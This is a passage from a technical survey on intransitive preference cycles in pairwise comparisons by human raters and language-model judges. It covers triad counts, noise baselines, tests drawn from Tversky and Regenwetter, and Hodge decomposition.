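When some pairs have no winner, Tarjan's algorithm also finds cycles that a search for circular triads misses. For example, A may beat B, B beat C, C beat D and D beat A, while nobody compared A with C or B with D. Qian and colleagues count only triads, but found that on SummEval, a collection of news summaries, rates of four-response cycles closely tracked those of circular triads.

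Liu and colleagues propose reporting a dataset's cycle incidence rate, the share of prompts whose graph contains at least one cycle. The rate is easy to compute and doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but a prompt with one small cycle counts as much as one whose comparisons are completely inconsistent.

### Counting circular triads from win totals

If every pair has a winner, the number of circular triads follows from how many comparisons each response won. In any triple that is not circular, exactly one response beats the other two. A response with s wins is at the top of s(s − 1)/2 triples, one for each pair of responses it beat. Adding these up gives the number of transitive triples, and the rest must be circular:

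T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2,

where n is the number of responses and the sum runs over all of them.

In the example, A, B and C have two wins each and D has none. The four responses form four triples. A, B and C each beat both other responses in one triple, which leaves 4 − 3 = 1 circular triad.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, revive a measure that Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced in 1940 to check the reliability of judges. The coefficient of consistency is

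ζ = 1 − T/T_max,

where T_max is the largest number of circular triads possible. It equals n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. The maximum occurs when the wins are spread as evenly as possible. For four responses it is two, with win totals of 2, 2, 1 and 1, so the example has a coefficient of 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

The example's coefficient of 0.5 is no better than the average for random answers. Random answers make a quarter of all triples circular, which is one triad in a set of four responses. Their average coefficient falls to 0.25 for ten responses and 0.09 for thirty, so coefficients from sets of different sizes are not comparable. A comparable measure is 1 − 4r, where r is the number of circular triads divided by the number of triples. At any size, it is 1 for perfect consistency and averages 0 for random answers, and it is 0 in the example.

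The judgments in the example are still not random, since A beats B in 88% of comparisons. The triad count does not reflect this margin because it uses only the direction of each arrow, and four responses can have only zero, one or two circular triads. A count from a single prompt with so few responses carries little information, so the average over many prompts is more useful.

### When some pairs are missing

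The formula based on win totals fails if raters skipped some pairs, because a response may have few wins only because it had few comparisons. Pokharel and colleagues instead look only at triples in which all three pairs have a result. They take the share of these that are circular and scale it up:

estimated ζ = 1 − (circular triads observed / complete triples observed) × M,

where M is the total number of triples divided by T_max. For four responses M is 4/2 = 2, and it approaches 4 as the number of responses grows.

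Suppose one of the six comparisons in the example is missing, which leaves two complete triples. If the missing comparison is one of the three on the cycle, neither triple is circular and the estimate is 1. If it is one of the three with D, one of the two triples is the cycle and the estimate is 1 − (1/2) × 2 = 0. Each estimate is wrong, but the estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over the six possible gaps equals the true value, 0.5.

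The precision depends on the number of complete triples, which falls quickly as more pairs are missing. If each pair has a 40% chance of being in the data, a triple is complete with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%. Thirty responses have 4,060 triples, so about 260 would be complete. With four responses, there would be an average of only about one complete triple for every four prompts. When there are few responses per prompt, it therefore makes sense to total the circular triples and the complete triples across all prompts before dividing the first total by the second.

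The estimator also requires that the chance of comparing a pair does not depend on the result. Many collection schemes violate this requirement. For example, Xu and colleagues propose a tournament that saves money by matching each new model against those closest to it in strength. This collects more near-ties than random sampling would, and most cycles occur among near-ties.

Pokharel and colleagues had three small open-weight models compare households by need for housing assistance and emergency patients by urgency. They sampled 40% of the pairs among several hundred cases. The estimated coefficients ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, so 1.8% to 5.2% of triples were circular.

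When they repeated the calculation on random subsets of the cases, the share of circular triads stayed about the same at every subset size. In a Bradley-Terry model with equally spaced scores, the share falls as the number of items grows, so they conclude that the judges' errors do not depend on how far apart two cases are. This does not follow, because each item added to their Bradley-Terry model extends the range of scores, and most triples eventually contain items that are far apart. A random subset of a fixed pool covers much the same range as the whole pool, and its expected share of circular triads equals the pool's for any judge.

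### Using the strength of preferences

Counting arrows treats a 51% win and a 99% win alike, so Xu and colleagues add a graded measure. For each pair in a triple, they use the other two pairs' win rates to predict its win rate under Bradley-Terry. The log-odds of A over B should equal the log-odds of A over C minus those of B over C. (The paper's formula has the sign of the exponent reversed.) They then compare the observed and predicted win rates using the Jensen–Shannon divergence and average the result over the three pairs. The divergence is zero for identical probabilities and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms.

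In the example, A's log-odds against C are −1 and B's are 2. The predicted log-odds for A over B are therefore −1 − 2 = −3, or a 5% chance of winning, but the observed rate is 88%. The prediction for B over C is also 5%, against an observed 88%, and the prediction for A over C is 98%, against an observed 27%. The average divergence for this triple is 0.38. It is 0.01 for A, B and D, whose majorities are transitive but whose log-odds do not quite add up. A triad count would record one violation in the first triple and none in the second, so it would miss the small discrepancy in the second.

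The measure needs a win probability for each pair. Estimating this from people requires many raters per pair. Xu and colleagues instead use the probabilities that the judge assigns to its two possible answers. These reflect the judge's confidence in a single reading, which may differ from how often it would choose a given response if asked repeatedly.

### Measured rates for language-model judges

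The published rates range from zero to nearly two thirds, but much of this variation comes from the way researchers counted:

| Study | Items compared | Ties | Circular triples | Prompts with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (*Voting with the Graph*) | 4 chatbot answers | No arrow | about 1–4% (inferred) | 5.0% (GPT-5.2), 8.2% (DeepSeek-V3.2) |
| Xu and colleagues | 3 chatbot answers | None | 0.2–2.9% (GPT-4-Turbo) | The same |
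| Gupta and Kumar | 8 summaries | Best of three votes | 0.8–4.1% | 33–50% |
| Hu and colleagues | 10 chatbot answers | No arrow | Not reported | 38–64% (GPT-4o) |
| Brocai and Becker | 200 school texts or essays | Order reversals | 0.0% | Does not apply |
| Pokharel and colleagues | 325–698 cases | Judge may declare one | 1.8–5.2% | Does not apply |
| Random answers | 4 | None | 25% | 62.5% |
| Random answers | 10 | None | 25% | Over 99.9% |

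The number of responses per prompt has the largest effect on how often cycles appear. Pairwise comparisons of four responses have 64 possible outcomes, of which 24 are consistent with a ranking, so random answers produce a cycle 62.5% of the time. With ten responses, only about one outcome in ten million is consistent with a ranking. A careful judge also has many more chances to make a mistake that creates a cycle, because ten responses form 120 triples instead of four.

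In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) report both the share of triples that are circular and the share of articles with at least one cycle, using the same judgments. Four judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 news articles for coherence. At most 4.1% of triples were circular, but between a third and a half of the articles had at least one cycle. When one of the judges rated fluency, two thirds of the articles did. The cycles were also unevenly spread. On one article, 30% of a judge's triples were circular, more than random answers would produce on average. They recommend reporting the share of affected documents along with the overall rate, since a low average can hide a few prompts on which the judge is useless.

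The studies look more alike when compared by the share of triples that are circular than by the share of prompts with a cycle. If four responses have a cycle and no ties, one or two of their four triples are circular. GPT-5.2's rate of 5.0% of prompts therefore corresponds to between 1.3% and 2.5% of triples, and DeepSeek-V3.2's 8.2% to between 2.1% and 4.1%. These are about the same as the rates in the summaries study, although the shares of affected prompts differ by a factor of about five.

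The same caution applies to an older and more alarming result. In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o compare ten answers that Llama 3 70B had written to each problem. GPT-4o's preferences contained cycles on 64% of programming problems and 38% of mathematics problems. But a problem counts as affected even if it has only one circular triad, so the rate for programming could be as low as about 0.5% of triples. Several of the ten answers to each problem are probably also equally good, which gives the judge little basis for choosing between them.

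### Close responses, ties and position bias

Cycles are also more common when the responses are more similar. Xu and colleagues chose trios of models by their AlpacaEval scores and had GPT-4-Turbo compare their answers to 805 instructions. When the three models' scores were far apart, 0.25% of the instructions produced a cycle. When all three scores were close, 2.9% did. Counting violations that involve ties raised these figures to 4.0% and 8.5%. The sets in *Voting with the Graph* contain one good response and three rejected ones, so at least some of their comparisons should be easy. Four good answers from the same model could well produce more cycles.

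For the weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate of transitivity violations depended heavily on whether ties were counted. With ties included, it violated transitivity on 21% to 23% of instructions, several times as often as GPT-4-Turbo. When only loops were counted, its rate was at most 2.0%, and on the three close models it was lower than GPT-4-Turbo's. Its choices depended mainly on which answer came first, so averaging over both orders pushed most of its win probabilities close to 50%. Xu and colleagues suspect that fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, decided the rest; a judge that always picked the longer answer would never produce a cycle.

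Declaring more ties lowers the cycle incidence rate in the same way, by removing arrows that could have closed loops. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B two prompts with the same criteria, one with instructions to find a winner whenever possible and the other with instructions to declare a tie when in doubt. With the second prompt, the cycle rate fell from 5.7% to 2.3%, but accuracy at picking the chosen response also fell, from 82.0% to 76.8%.

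Position bias accounts for many of the violations. For the three close models, Xu and colleagues split the instructions by whether GPT-4-Turbo kept all three verdicts when the order changed. With ties included, transitivity failed on 1 of the 217 consistent instructions and on 67 of the other 588. Averaging the judgments from both orders, instead of picking one order at random, reduced violations by 17% to 44% across the four trios.

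They conclude that position bias is not the only cause, since violations also occur on consistent instructions. A single case is weak evidence for that, but another of their experiments also suggests it. When GPT-4-Turbo reasoned step by step before answering, the number of instructions on which its verdicts stayed the same after a change of order rose from 217 to 301, yet the number of cycles also rose, from 23 to 47. These counts don't show whether such cycles recur when the same judge sees the same pairs again.

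Brocai and Becker question whether the rate is a good guide to a judge's quality. They had six judges compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality, showing each pair in both orders. Because they counted a pair as a tie whenever the verdict changed with the order, they found no loops, but between 3.6% and 29.3% of triples had two tied pairs and one pair with a winner. The least consistent judge, Google's small Gemma 3 4B, gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of the school-text pairs. The ranking from its judgments still correlated with the teachers' ranking at 0.68, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which gave the same verdict on 78%.

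Their explanation is that inconsistent verdicts fall mostly on close pairs, where a mistake barely affects the ranking. Across the judges, consistency on pairs that people ranked far apart correlated strongly with ranking accuracy (0.90). The overall rate of transitivity violations had a weaker correlation (−0.61) that was not statistically significant, though a moderate relationship would be hard to detect with only 12 data points. A cycle among three near-equal answers therefore deserves less attention during data cleaning than one that includes a comparison most raters would find easy.

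### Rates for human raters

All of these rates are for language-model judges. Comparable figures for people who compare chatbot answers are hard to find, largely because the usual study designs cannot produce them. In SummEval, for example, human annotators scored each summary from 1 to 5, and such scores cannot form cycles. The language-model judges can form cycles because researchers later had them compare the summaries in pairs. The 31% from Tversky's experiment with college applicants is not a substitute, because he screened his participants.

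Amidei proposes using transitivity as a routine check on human annotators. The usual check is to ask the same question again later, which costs extra and may catch the annotator tired or bored. Checking triples for transitivity doesn't require repeated questions. To correct for chance, Amidei takes the share of an annotator's triples that are transitive, subtracts the 48% expected by chance when ties are possible, and divides by the remaining 52%. An annotator who is transitive on 90% of triples would score (0.90 − 0.48)/0.52, or 0.81. The paper illustrates the theory with an invented example and doesn't test it on real annotators.

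Amidei also warns that the check works poorly for a criterion as broad as overall quality, because an annotator may judge one pair on grammar and the next on fluency. People who compare chatbot answers usually use a similarly broad criterion, so a high rate of cycles in their judgments would not by itself mean that they were careless.

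## Telling random error from a real cycle

A cycle is real if it would remain after the same raters judged the same pairs many more times under the same conditions; otherwise it is a random error. A Condorcet cycle is real in this sense, even though no single rater has cyclic preferences. Counting cycles does not separate the two kinds, because raters who agree on one set of scores still produce cycles when their votes are noisy.

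### How many cycles noise produces

Suppose A, B and C have Bradley-Terry scores 0.5 apart, with A the highest, and each pair gets one vote. A beats B 62% of the time, B beats C 62% and A beats C 73%. The votes form the loop A over B, B over C, C over A with probability 0.62 × 0.62 × 0.27, or just over 10%. The opposite loop is equally likely, so about 21% of such triads are circular although the scores are perfectly transitive. The share falls quickly as the gaps widen:

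| Gap between neighboring scores | Better response wins against its neighbor | Circular triads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 21% |
| 1 | 73% | 13% |
| 2 | 88% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.4% |

A circular share of 10% would be surprisingly high for responses of clearly different quality and surprisingly low for near-ties. A count therefore needs a baseline for the particular dataset, which a simulation can provide:

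1. Fit Bradley-Terry scores to the comparisons.
2. For every judgment in the dataset, draw a new winner at random with the fitted win probability.
3. Apply the same majority and tie rules as in the real data and count the circular triads.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the simulated datasets have as many circular triads as the real one, noise around the fitted scores is an unlikely explanation.

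The fitted scores can bias this baseline in either direction. With few votes, they tend to be too far apart. If A happens to win all its votes, its fitted score has no upper limit and the simulated votes never go against it, so the baseline is too low. Taking the scores from other judgments, or from a reward model trained on many prompts, helps reduce this bias.

Real cycles have the opposite effect because they pull the fitted scores together. For the three equal groups of raters in a Condorcet cycle, Bradley-Terry gives equal scores and predicts that 25% of single-vote triads will be circular. The true figure is 33%, so even a two-to-one cycle is hard to detect from the count. The gap is larger in the four-response example, where the fitted scores predict that 23% of triads of A, B and C will be circular, while the actual win rates give 57%.

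The number of circular triads also depends on which pair of items has the mistake. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of 102 items in a consistent order with one arrow reversed. Reversing the arrow between two items that are two places apart creates one circular triad, while reversing the arrow between the top and bottom items creates 100.

### The direction of the loops

The direction of the loops is often more informative than their number. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds around a loop sum to zero, so both directions are equally likely, and an excess of one is evidence against the model. In the four-response example, single votes form the loop A over B, B over C, C over A 57% of the time and the reverse loop 0.4% of the time. For the Condorcet groups, the rates are 30% and 4%, a ratio of eight to one, although the total number of loops was only slightly above the baseline.

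Bradley-Terry also limits how often a particular three-item loop can occur. If p is a pair's win rate, the chances of the loop's two directions multiply to the product of p(1 − p) over the three pairs, which is at most (1/4)³, or 1/64. The model makes the two directions equally likely, so neither can have a chance above 1/8. A loop that recurs in the same direction in more than 12.5% of fresh attempts is too frequent for Bradley-Terry to explain.

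Pooling loop directions across prompts requires labels that mean the same thing on every prompt, such as which model wrote each response or how the responses rank by length. Without such labels, a loop from A to B to C on one prompt is unrelated to a loop from A to B to C on another.

A rater can have an underlying ranking and still produce more loops in one direction than the other. The rater from the earlier example, who gets a fifth of all pairs wrong, produces one loop four times as often as the other. Her errors are as common on A against C as on the closer pairs, whereas under Bradley-Terry they would be rarer on A against C.

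Some datasets pass the check because of how they were built. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley-Terry holds automatically if the winning and losing responses to a prompt come independently from two separate distributions. This happens when a developer makes synthetic comparisons by always labelling a strong model's answer as the winner and a weak model's answer as the loser.

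### The sum of the win rates round a loop

A different check tests whether the win rates could come from a pool of transitive rankings. Take any ranking of A, B and C and three statements about it: A is above B, B is above C, and C is above A. They cannot all be true, since that would be a cycle, and they cannot all be false, since that would be the reverse cycle. Every ranking therefore makes either one or two of them true. If each judgment comes from some ranking, drawn at random without regard to the pair on display, the win rates are averages over those rankings, so

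1 ≤ P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) + P(C beats A) ≤ 2.

Psychologists call this the triangle inequality. The Condorcet groups reach the limit of 2 exactly, because each of the three win rates is two thirds. In the four-response example, the sum is 0.88 + 0.88 + 0.73 = 2.49. No mixture of raters with transitive rankings could produce that sum if each pair went to a random sample of those raters.

Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate the idea with two academic advisers who choose where to meet their students. One always picks the place nearest to where she teaches that day. Because she teaches in three buildings, she picks A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, even though her ranking is transitive on every occasion. The other picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90%, and A over C 70%. His majority choices are transitive, but his rates of picking A over B, B over C and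 C over A add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1. That sum can't exceed 2 for any mixture of transitive rankings, so no such mixture can explain his choices.

With up to five responses, the inequalities are sufficient as well as necessary. If every triple satisfies them, some mixture of rankings reproduces all the win rates exactly. With six or more responses, win rates can satisfy every inequality and still not come from any mixture.

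Random slips cannot explain the 2.49 either. As long as raters slip less than half the time, their errors pull each win rate towards 50%. All three rates are above 50%, so the sum would be even higher without errors. The second adviser's choices are weaker evidence. He could rank the places A, B, C and slip 10% of the time between A and B, 10% between B and C, and 30% between A and C, although it would be odd to slip most often on the pair that is furthest apart.

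Rankings may still depend on which pair is being compared. The sum can reach 3 if a rater thinks of a patient when comparing two of the pairs and a doctor when comparing the third, or if raters with different tastes judge different pairs. Randomly assigning raters to pairs rules out the second explanation, but not the first.

### What Regenwetter and colleagues tested

Tversky's participants produced majority loops when they chose repeatedly between the same gambles. Regenwetter and colleagues object that a person who moves between several transitive rankings can also produce these loops, as the first adviser does, so they tested whether the choices could come from a mixture of rankings. Sampling error alone can push the sum of the three win rates around a loop above 2, the most a mixture allows, so they used a likelihood-ratio test designed for inequalities. It compares how likely the data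 are under the observed win rates and under the closest rates that a mixture allows.

In a reanalysis of Tversky's data, six of the eight participants had win rates outside the permitted range, but only one exceeded it significantly at the 5% level. For example, the first participant's five win rates around the loop from a to e add up to 4.10. The limit is 4, because a ranking can agree with at most four of the five arrows. With 20 choices per pair, the standard error of the sum is about 0.19, so the excess is only about half a standard error.

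They also tested 107 published datasets that combined many people's choices. Twelve fell outside the range. Four of those did so significantly, about as many as a 5% false-alarm rate would produce. These datasets are weak evidence about individuals, because one person's loops can cancel another's.

Their own experiment is better evidence. They recruited 18 students without screening them. Within each of three sets of five gambles, each student chose between every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. The first set was Tversky's, with the prizes adjusted for inflation to 2007 dollars. In the second, all the gambles had the same average payout. The third offered prizes such as sandwiches and movie rentals instead of cash. For 17 of the 18 students, the choices in all three sets fitted a mixture of transitive rankings. The other student's choices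 fitted in the third set but not in either cash set.

Regenwetter and colleagues attribute the two failures to chance, since 54 tests at the 5% level should produce two or three false alarms. That reasonably explains the number of failures, but both had p-values below 0.01 and came from the same person, which would be unlikely by chance.

The experiment also shows that a raw count of circular triples can be badly misleading. In each set of gambles, each student went through ten triples 20 times, for a total of 200. One student's choices were circular in 55 of the 200, more than coin tosses would produce on average, yet they fitted a mixture of rankings. The student whose choices did not fit such a mixture had only 29 circular triples in the first set.

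A study of this size can miss moderate cycles. To estimate its power, Regenwetter and colleagues picked 1,000 sets of win rates at random from outside the permitted range and simulated an experiment for each. The test detected a violation in 76.6% of the experiments, but many of the sets lay far outside the range, where violations are easier to detect. For a single loop of three gambles with 20 choices per pair, a simple test has an 80% chance of detecting a violation only if the true win rates around the loop sum to about 2.4 or more. The results are therefore evidence against strong cycles in most people, but not against weak ones.

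### Replies and later tests

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence that some people have intransitive preferences is weak, but disagrees with the method. Suppose someone answers the same three questions in 100 separate blocks. In 66 blocks she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 she chooses the reverse loop. Every block is circular, but the three win rates of 0.66 sum to 1.98, which is below the limit of 2, so she passes the test. Passing therefore does not establish transitivity, although a sum above 2 can count against it.

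Birnbaum recommends recording which answers occur together in a block, as well as the win rate of each pair. Regenwetter and colleagues assume that a person draws a new ranking for every judgment, independently of the last. Birnbaum thinks it more plausible that a person keeps the same preferences throughout a block and makes occasional slips. Researchers can measure the slip rate, e, by asking each question twice in a block. The two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so a person who contradicts herself 32% of the time has a slip rate of 20%.

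Birnbaum uses an invented dataset of 200 blocks to show how much this can matter. The loop from A to B to C appears in 71 blocks, and the sum of the win rates is 1.80, well within the limit. If the answers in a block were independent, the loop would appear in only about 55. The data almost perfectly fit a model in which the person has cyclic preferences in 66% of the blocks and ranks the options A, C, B in the rest, with slip rates of about 20%. The best model with only transitive preferences fits badly.

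Later work has not settled how common people with intransitive preferences are. *Risky decision making* reports that recent attempts to replicate Tversky's study found few such people. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, fitted a model of comparison by criterion to six replications and found many people whose majority choices violated transitivity in the way the model predicted. That alone would not convince Regenwetter and colleagues, because a mixture of rankings can also produce majority loops. However, a mixture gives no reason to expect the loops to run in the predicted direction.

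Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use response times as well as choice frequencies, which can help because people usually take longer over close decisions. They conclude that a substantial proportion of the transitivity violations in two datasets reflect real nontransitive preferences, which no model of transitive preferences with noisy choices can explain. So some people probably have real cycles, but a loop in one person's majority choices is not enough to identify a real one.

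### The same tests on language models

Researchers can read a language model's choice probabilities directly, which removes sampling error. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) gave 20 open-weight models five sets of Tversky-style gambles in six formats. They read the probability of each answer and averaged it over both presentation orders.

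Of the 6,000 triads, 330 (5.5%) were circular. Random slips cannot have caused these loops, because Song and colleagues did not sample any answers. In 222 of them, the model favored the larger prize between neighboring gambles and the better chance of winning between distant ones, as Tversky's participants did. The other 108 went the opposite way. The triads are not independent, and one model, Qwen 3 30B, supplied 54 of the 222, which makes this surplus less decisive. Fourteen models had more loops in Tversky's direction, five had more in the other and one had no loops. If the models were independent, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

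Most of the models satisfied the triangle inequality most of the time. On average, they did so in 25.2 of 30 combinations of gambles and format at the lowest temperature setting and 28.1 at the highest. Song and colleagues point out that this increase is not a sign of more coherent preferences, because raising the temperature spreads a model's probabilities more evenly. This pushes every choice towards 50%, and three probabilities of 50% add up to 1.5, which satisfies the inequality. Google's Gemma 3 27B satisfied it in only five or six combinations at any temperature.

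They also found that when 12 of the models could see their ten previous choices, the average number of passes fell from 26.4 to 16.7, which is a reason to judge each pair in a fresh conversation. Results also varied greatly with the order of the questions, with Llama 2 13B Base passing in anywhere from none to all 30 combinations. These gambles were chosen to provoke cycles, so the rates may not carry over to comparisons of chatbot answers.

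### Consistency within a run and stability across runs

Pokharel and colleagues distinguish consistency within a run, where one set of judgments contains few cycles, from stability across runs, where a second run gives much the same ranking. A judge could have either without the other. If it picked a random ranking at the start of each run and followed it throughout, it would never produce a cycle, but its rankings from different runs would be unrelated. If it always gave the same cyclic answers, its runs would be identical, but every one would contain the same cycles.

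Applied to individual verdicts, the distinction helps to diagnose cycles:

| | Verdicts stay the same when repeated | Verdicts change when repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Few cycles in each run | One stable ranking | A different ranking in each run |
| Many cycles in each run | Real cycles, or a fixed bias | Slips and near-ties |

In practice, too, a model can score high on one of these properties and low on the other. Among the three small models that ranked housing and emergency cases, Qwen2.5 had the most stable rankings on all four datasets but the lowest coefficient of consistency on three. Llama 3 had the highest coefficient on all four but the least stable rankings on two. For families in need of housing, Qwen's coefficient was 0.79 and its rankings from two runs correlated at 0.93, while Llama's figures were 0.87 and 0.88. On the emergency cases, all three models were about equally stable.

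Their measure of stability compares whole rankings from two different random samples of pairs, so it depends partly on how many pairs each run includes and does not show whether the judge would repeat its verdict on a given pair. Damage to part of the frontal lobe seems to have a similar effect in people, making their preferences unstable but leaving them transitive, according to *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*.

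Judging the same pairs repeatedly can fix low consistency within a run, but comparing more pairs once each cannot. Pokharel and colleagues' advice that no amount of additional data will help therefore applies only to adding new pairs. A judge that misjudges 20% of pairs at random produces loops in 16% of triples. If it judges each pair five times and the majority decides, the error rate falls to 5.8% and the share of triples with loops to 5.5%. The judgments themselves are inconsistent only if the loops persist after such repetition.

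### Are judges' cycles mostly random error?

Liu and colleagues, in *Voting with the Graph*, attribute cycles in language-model judges' preferences mainly to random error, but this is more an assumption of their analysis than a finding. They assume that a true ranking exists and that a judge has the same probability p of being correct on every pair. In an appendix, they acknowledge that answers with different strengths can lead to genuinely intransitive preferences.

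They trained language models on a judge's comparisons. Reversing the comparisons that seemed to cause cycles gave a score of 51.0 on the Arena-Hard benchmark, and leaving the cycles alone gave 51.6. They take this as evidence that the judge was uncertain about those pairs rather than reliably wrong. But each score varied by about 1.0 between training runs, so the difference is too small to support any conclusion.

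Under their noise model, where every pair has the same error rate p, a triple is circular with probability p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)², which simplifies to p(1 − p). This does not depend on how many responses there are or how far apart they lie. By contrast, Pokharel and colleagues prove that under Bradley-Terry, if neighboring items are always β apart in score, a triple whose top and bottom items are d places apart is circular with probability below 2e^(−βd). Nearly all circular triples therefore involve close neighbors. The number of close triples grows in proportion to the number of items n, while the number of all triples grows with n³, so the circular share falls as 1/n². In one of their simulations, with 30 items 0.3 apart, about 4% of triples were circular. With 300 such items, the share would be roughly a hundredth of that.

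In the study's data, the share stayed roughly constant as items were added. Because every subset came from one fixed pool, this result isn't enough to choose between the two noise models, although it seems to favor a uniform error rate.

Sorting the triples by distance would be a better test. If the error rate is uniform, triples of widely separated responses should form cycles as often as triples of close ones. Xu and colleagues found more than ten times as many cycles among answers from closely matched models as among answers from models far apart. This is evidence against a uniform rate, at least for GPT-4-Turbo.

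The direction of the loops provides another test. Given an independent ranking of the responses, one can compare the number of three-response loops in which only the top and bottom responses are the wrong way round with the number in which both neighboring pairs are. Bradley-Terry predicts equal numbers, whereas a uniform error rate of 5% predicts 19 loops of the first kind for every one of the second.

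Neither noise model accounts for judgments that repeatedly form the same loop. The loops that Song and colleagues found would recur, as would many loops from the kind of judge Chawla and colleagues describe, which alternates between rankings. Published cycle rates for chatbot answers mostly come from a single pass through the data, so they do not show what share of the loops would recur.

### Which checks to run, and how many judgments they need

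The cheapest check is to repeat the comparisons. The same judge compares each of the three pairs once more in 100 circular triads from different prompts, which requires 300 judgments. Only the new judgments should count, because the search selected triads whose first votes formed a loop. If the original loops were Bradley-Terry noise, at most about 12 or 13 should recur in the same direction, and 19 or more would be significant at the 5% level. The expected number would be at most about 15 under a uniform error rate, and at most about 30 if each judgment came from a freshly drawn ranking. For loops as strong as the one in the four-response example, it would be 57.

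A language-model judge at temperature zero usually gives the same answer when a comparison is repeated, so repetition is little help in telling random error from a real cycle. Reading the answer probabilities or varying the wording of the instructions is more useful.

The next step is to swap the order of the two responses, since repeating a comparison in the same order does not remove a fixed position bias. Running half of the repetitions in each order combines the two checks. Cycles that disappear when the results from both orders are averaged were due to the response order.

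If a loop remains and several raters contributed to it, the same raters should each judge all three pairs. Raters who only disagree with one another will produce few loops individually. If each rater had a 57% chance of producing a loop, about 13 raters would be enough to show that the rate is above 25%, the maximum under Bradley-Terry. Confirming a cycle in one particular person requires that person to repeat the comparisons.

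Separating the criteria comes last because raters have to judge every pair again for accuracy, clarity and anything else that might matter, and each criterion needs as many judgments as the original question.

The following approximate figures give an 80% chance of detecting an effect with a one-sided test at the 5% level:

| What one wants to show | Size of the effect | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
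| A majority is real | 88% | 10 per pair |
| | 73% | 27 per pair |
| | 60% | 150 per pair |
| | 55% | 620 per pair |
| The log-odds round a loop do not sum to zero | Three win rates of 67% | 20 per pair |
| The win rates round a loop sum to more than 2 | 2.49, as in the example | 15 per pair |
| | 2.1 | 400 per pair |
| The circular share exceeds the noise baseline | 5% against 2.8% | One per pair on 430 prompts |

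A majority loop is real only if all three majorities are, so the narrowest one determines how many judgments are needed to test the loop. In the four-response example, the narrowest is C's win over A, and testing the loop takes 27 judgments on each of the three pairs, or 81 in total. A loop of 60% majorities would take about 450 judgments for a single prompt.

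## Hodge decomposition: separating the ranking from the cyclic part

A cycle can persist when comparisons are repeated and still affect only a small part of the data. In the four-response example, the order of A, B and C is in dispute, but D loses to all three. Hodge decomposition splits the strengths of the comparisons into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic part, and measures the size of each. Jiang, Lim and colleagues brought the idea from geometry and physics to ranking in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008). Later papers call the ranking method HodgeRank.

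### Comparison strengths as flows

The method starts by assigning each compared pair a number, Y(A, B), which is positive if A beats B and grows with the strength of the preference. Reversing the pair flips the sign, so Y(B, A) = −Y(A, B). Y can be the log-odds, for example, in which case an 88% win rate for A over B gives Y(A, B) of about 2. Jiang and colleagues treat these numbers as flows along the edges of a graph. If each response has a score s and every flow equals the difference between the scores of the two responses it connects, flow always runs from higher scores to lower ones and cannot circulate.

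Exchange rates are an example of data with no cyclic part. Jiang and colleagues took the logarithms of the rates between seven currencies on a day in 2007 and found that they summed to zero round every loop. Otherwise, traders could have made money by changing dollars into yen, yen into euros and euros back into dollars. Each currency can therefore be given a single value, and the rate between any two currencies follows from their values.

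Preferences have no traders to iron out the discrepancies, so the method looks for the scores that come closest. It minimizes

Σ w(i, j) × [Y(i, j) − (s(i) − s(j))]²,

where the sum runs over the compared pairs and the weight w(i, j) is usually the number of judgments on the pair. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with one linear equation per response.

The remainder is the part of the original flows that the scores don't reproduce. At the least-squares minimum, each response's remainders, multiplied by their weights, sum to zero. As much therefore flows into each response as out of it, so the remainder can only run in loops. The zero sums also imply that the weighted sum of squares of the original flows equals that of the score differences plus that of the remainder. Jiang and colleagues call the remainder's share of this total the cyclicity ratio.

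If raters compared every pair equally often, a response's score is the sum of its flows to all the others, divided by the number of responses. When the flows are margins of victory, this gives the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule.

### The four-response example

A has log-odds of 2 against B, −1 against C and 3 against D, so its score is (2 − 1 + 3)/4 = 1. The same calculation gives 0.5 for B, 0 for C and −1.5 for D. Subtracting the score differences from the log-odds leaves the remainder:

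| Comparison | Log-odds | Score difference | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B over C | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| C over A | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| A over D | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| B over D | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C over D | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Sum of squares | 23 | 14 | 9 |

The cyclic share is 9/23, or 39%. The three comparisons among A, B and C account for 8.5 of the 9, so nearly all of the inconsistency is in the cycle.

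The curl of a triangle is the sum of the flows around it, which Bradley-Terry requires to be zero. The loop A, B, C has a curl of 5. The other three triangles have curls of 1 (A, B, D), 3 (A, D, C) and 1 (B, C, D), although none of them contains a cycle of majorities. If raters compared every pair equally often, the remainder on a pair is the sum of the curls of the triangles that contain it, taken in the pair's direction, divided by the number of responses. For C over A that is (5 + 3)/4 = 2. The cyclic total here is the sum of the squared curls divided by the number of responses, which is (25 + 1 + 9 + 1)/4 = 9.

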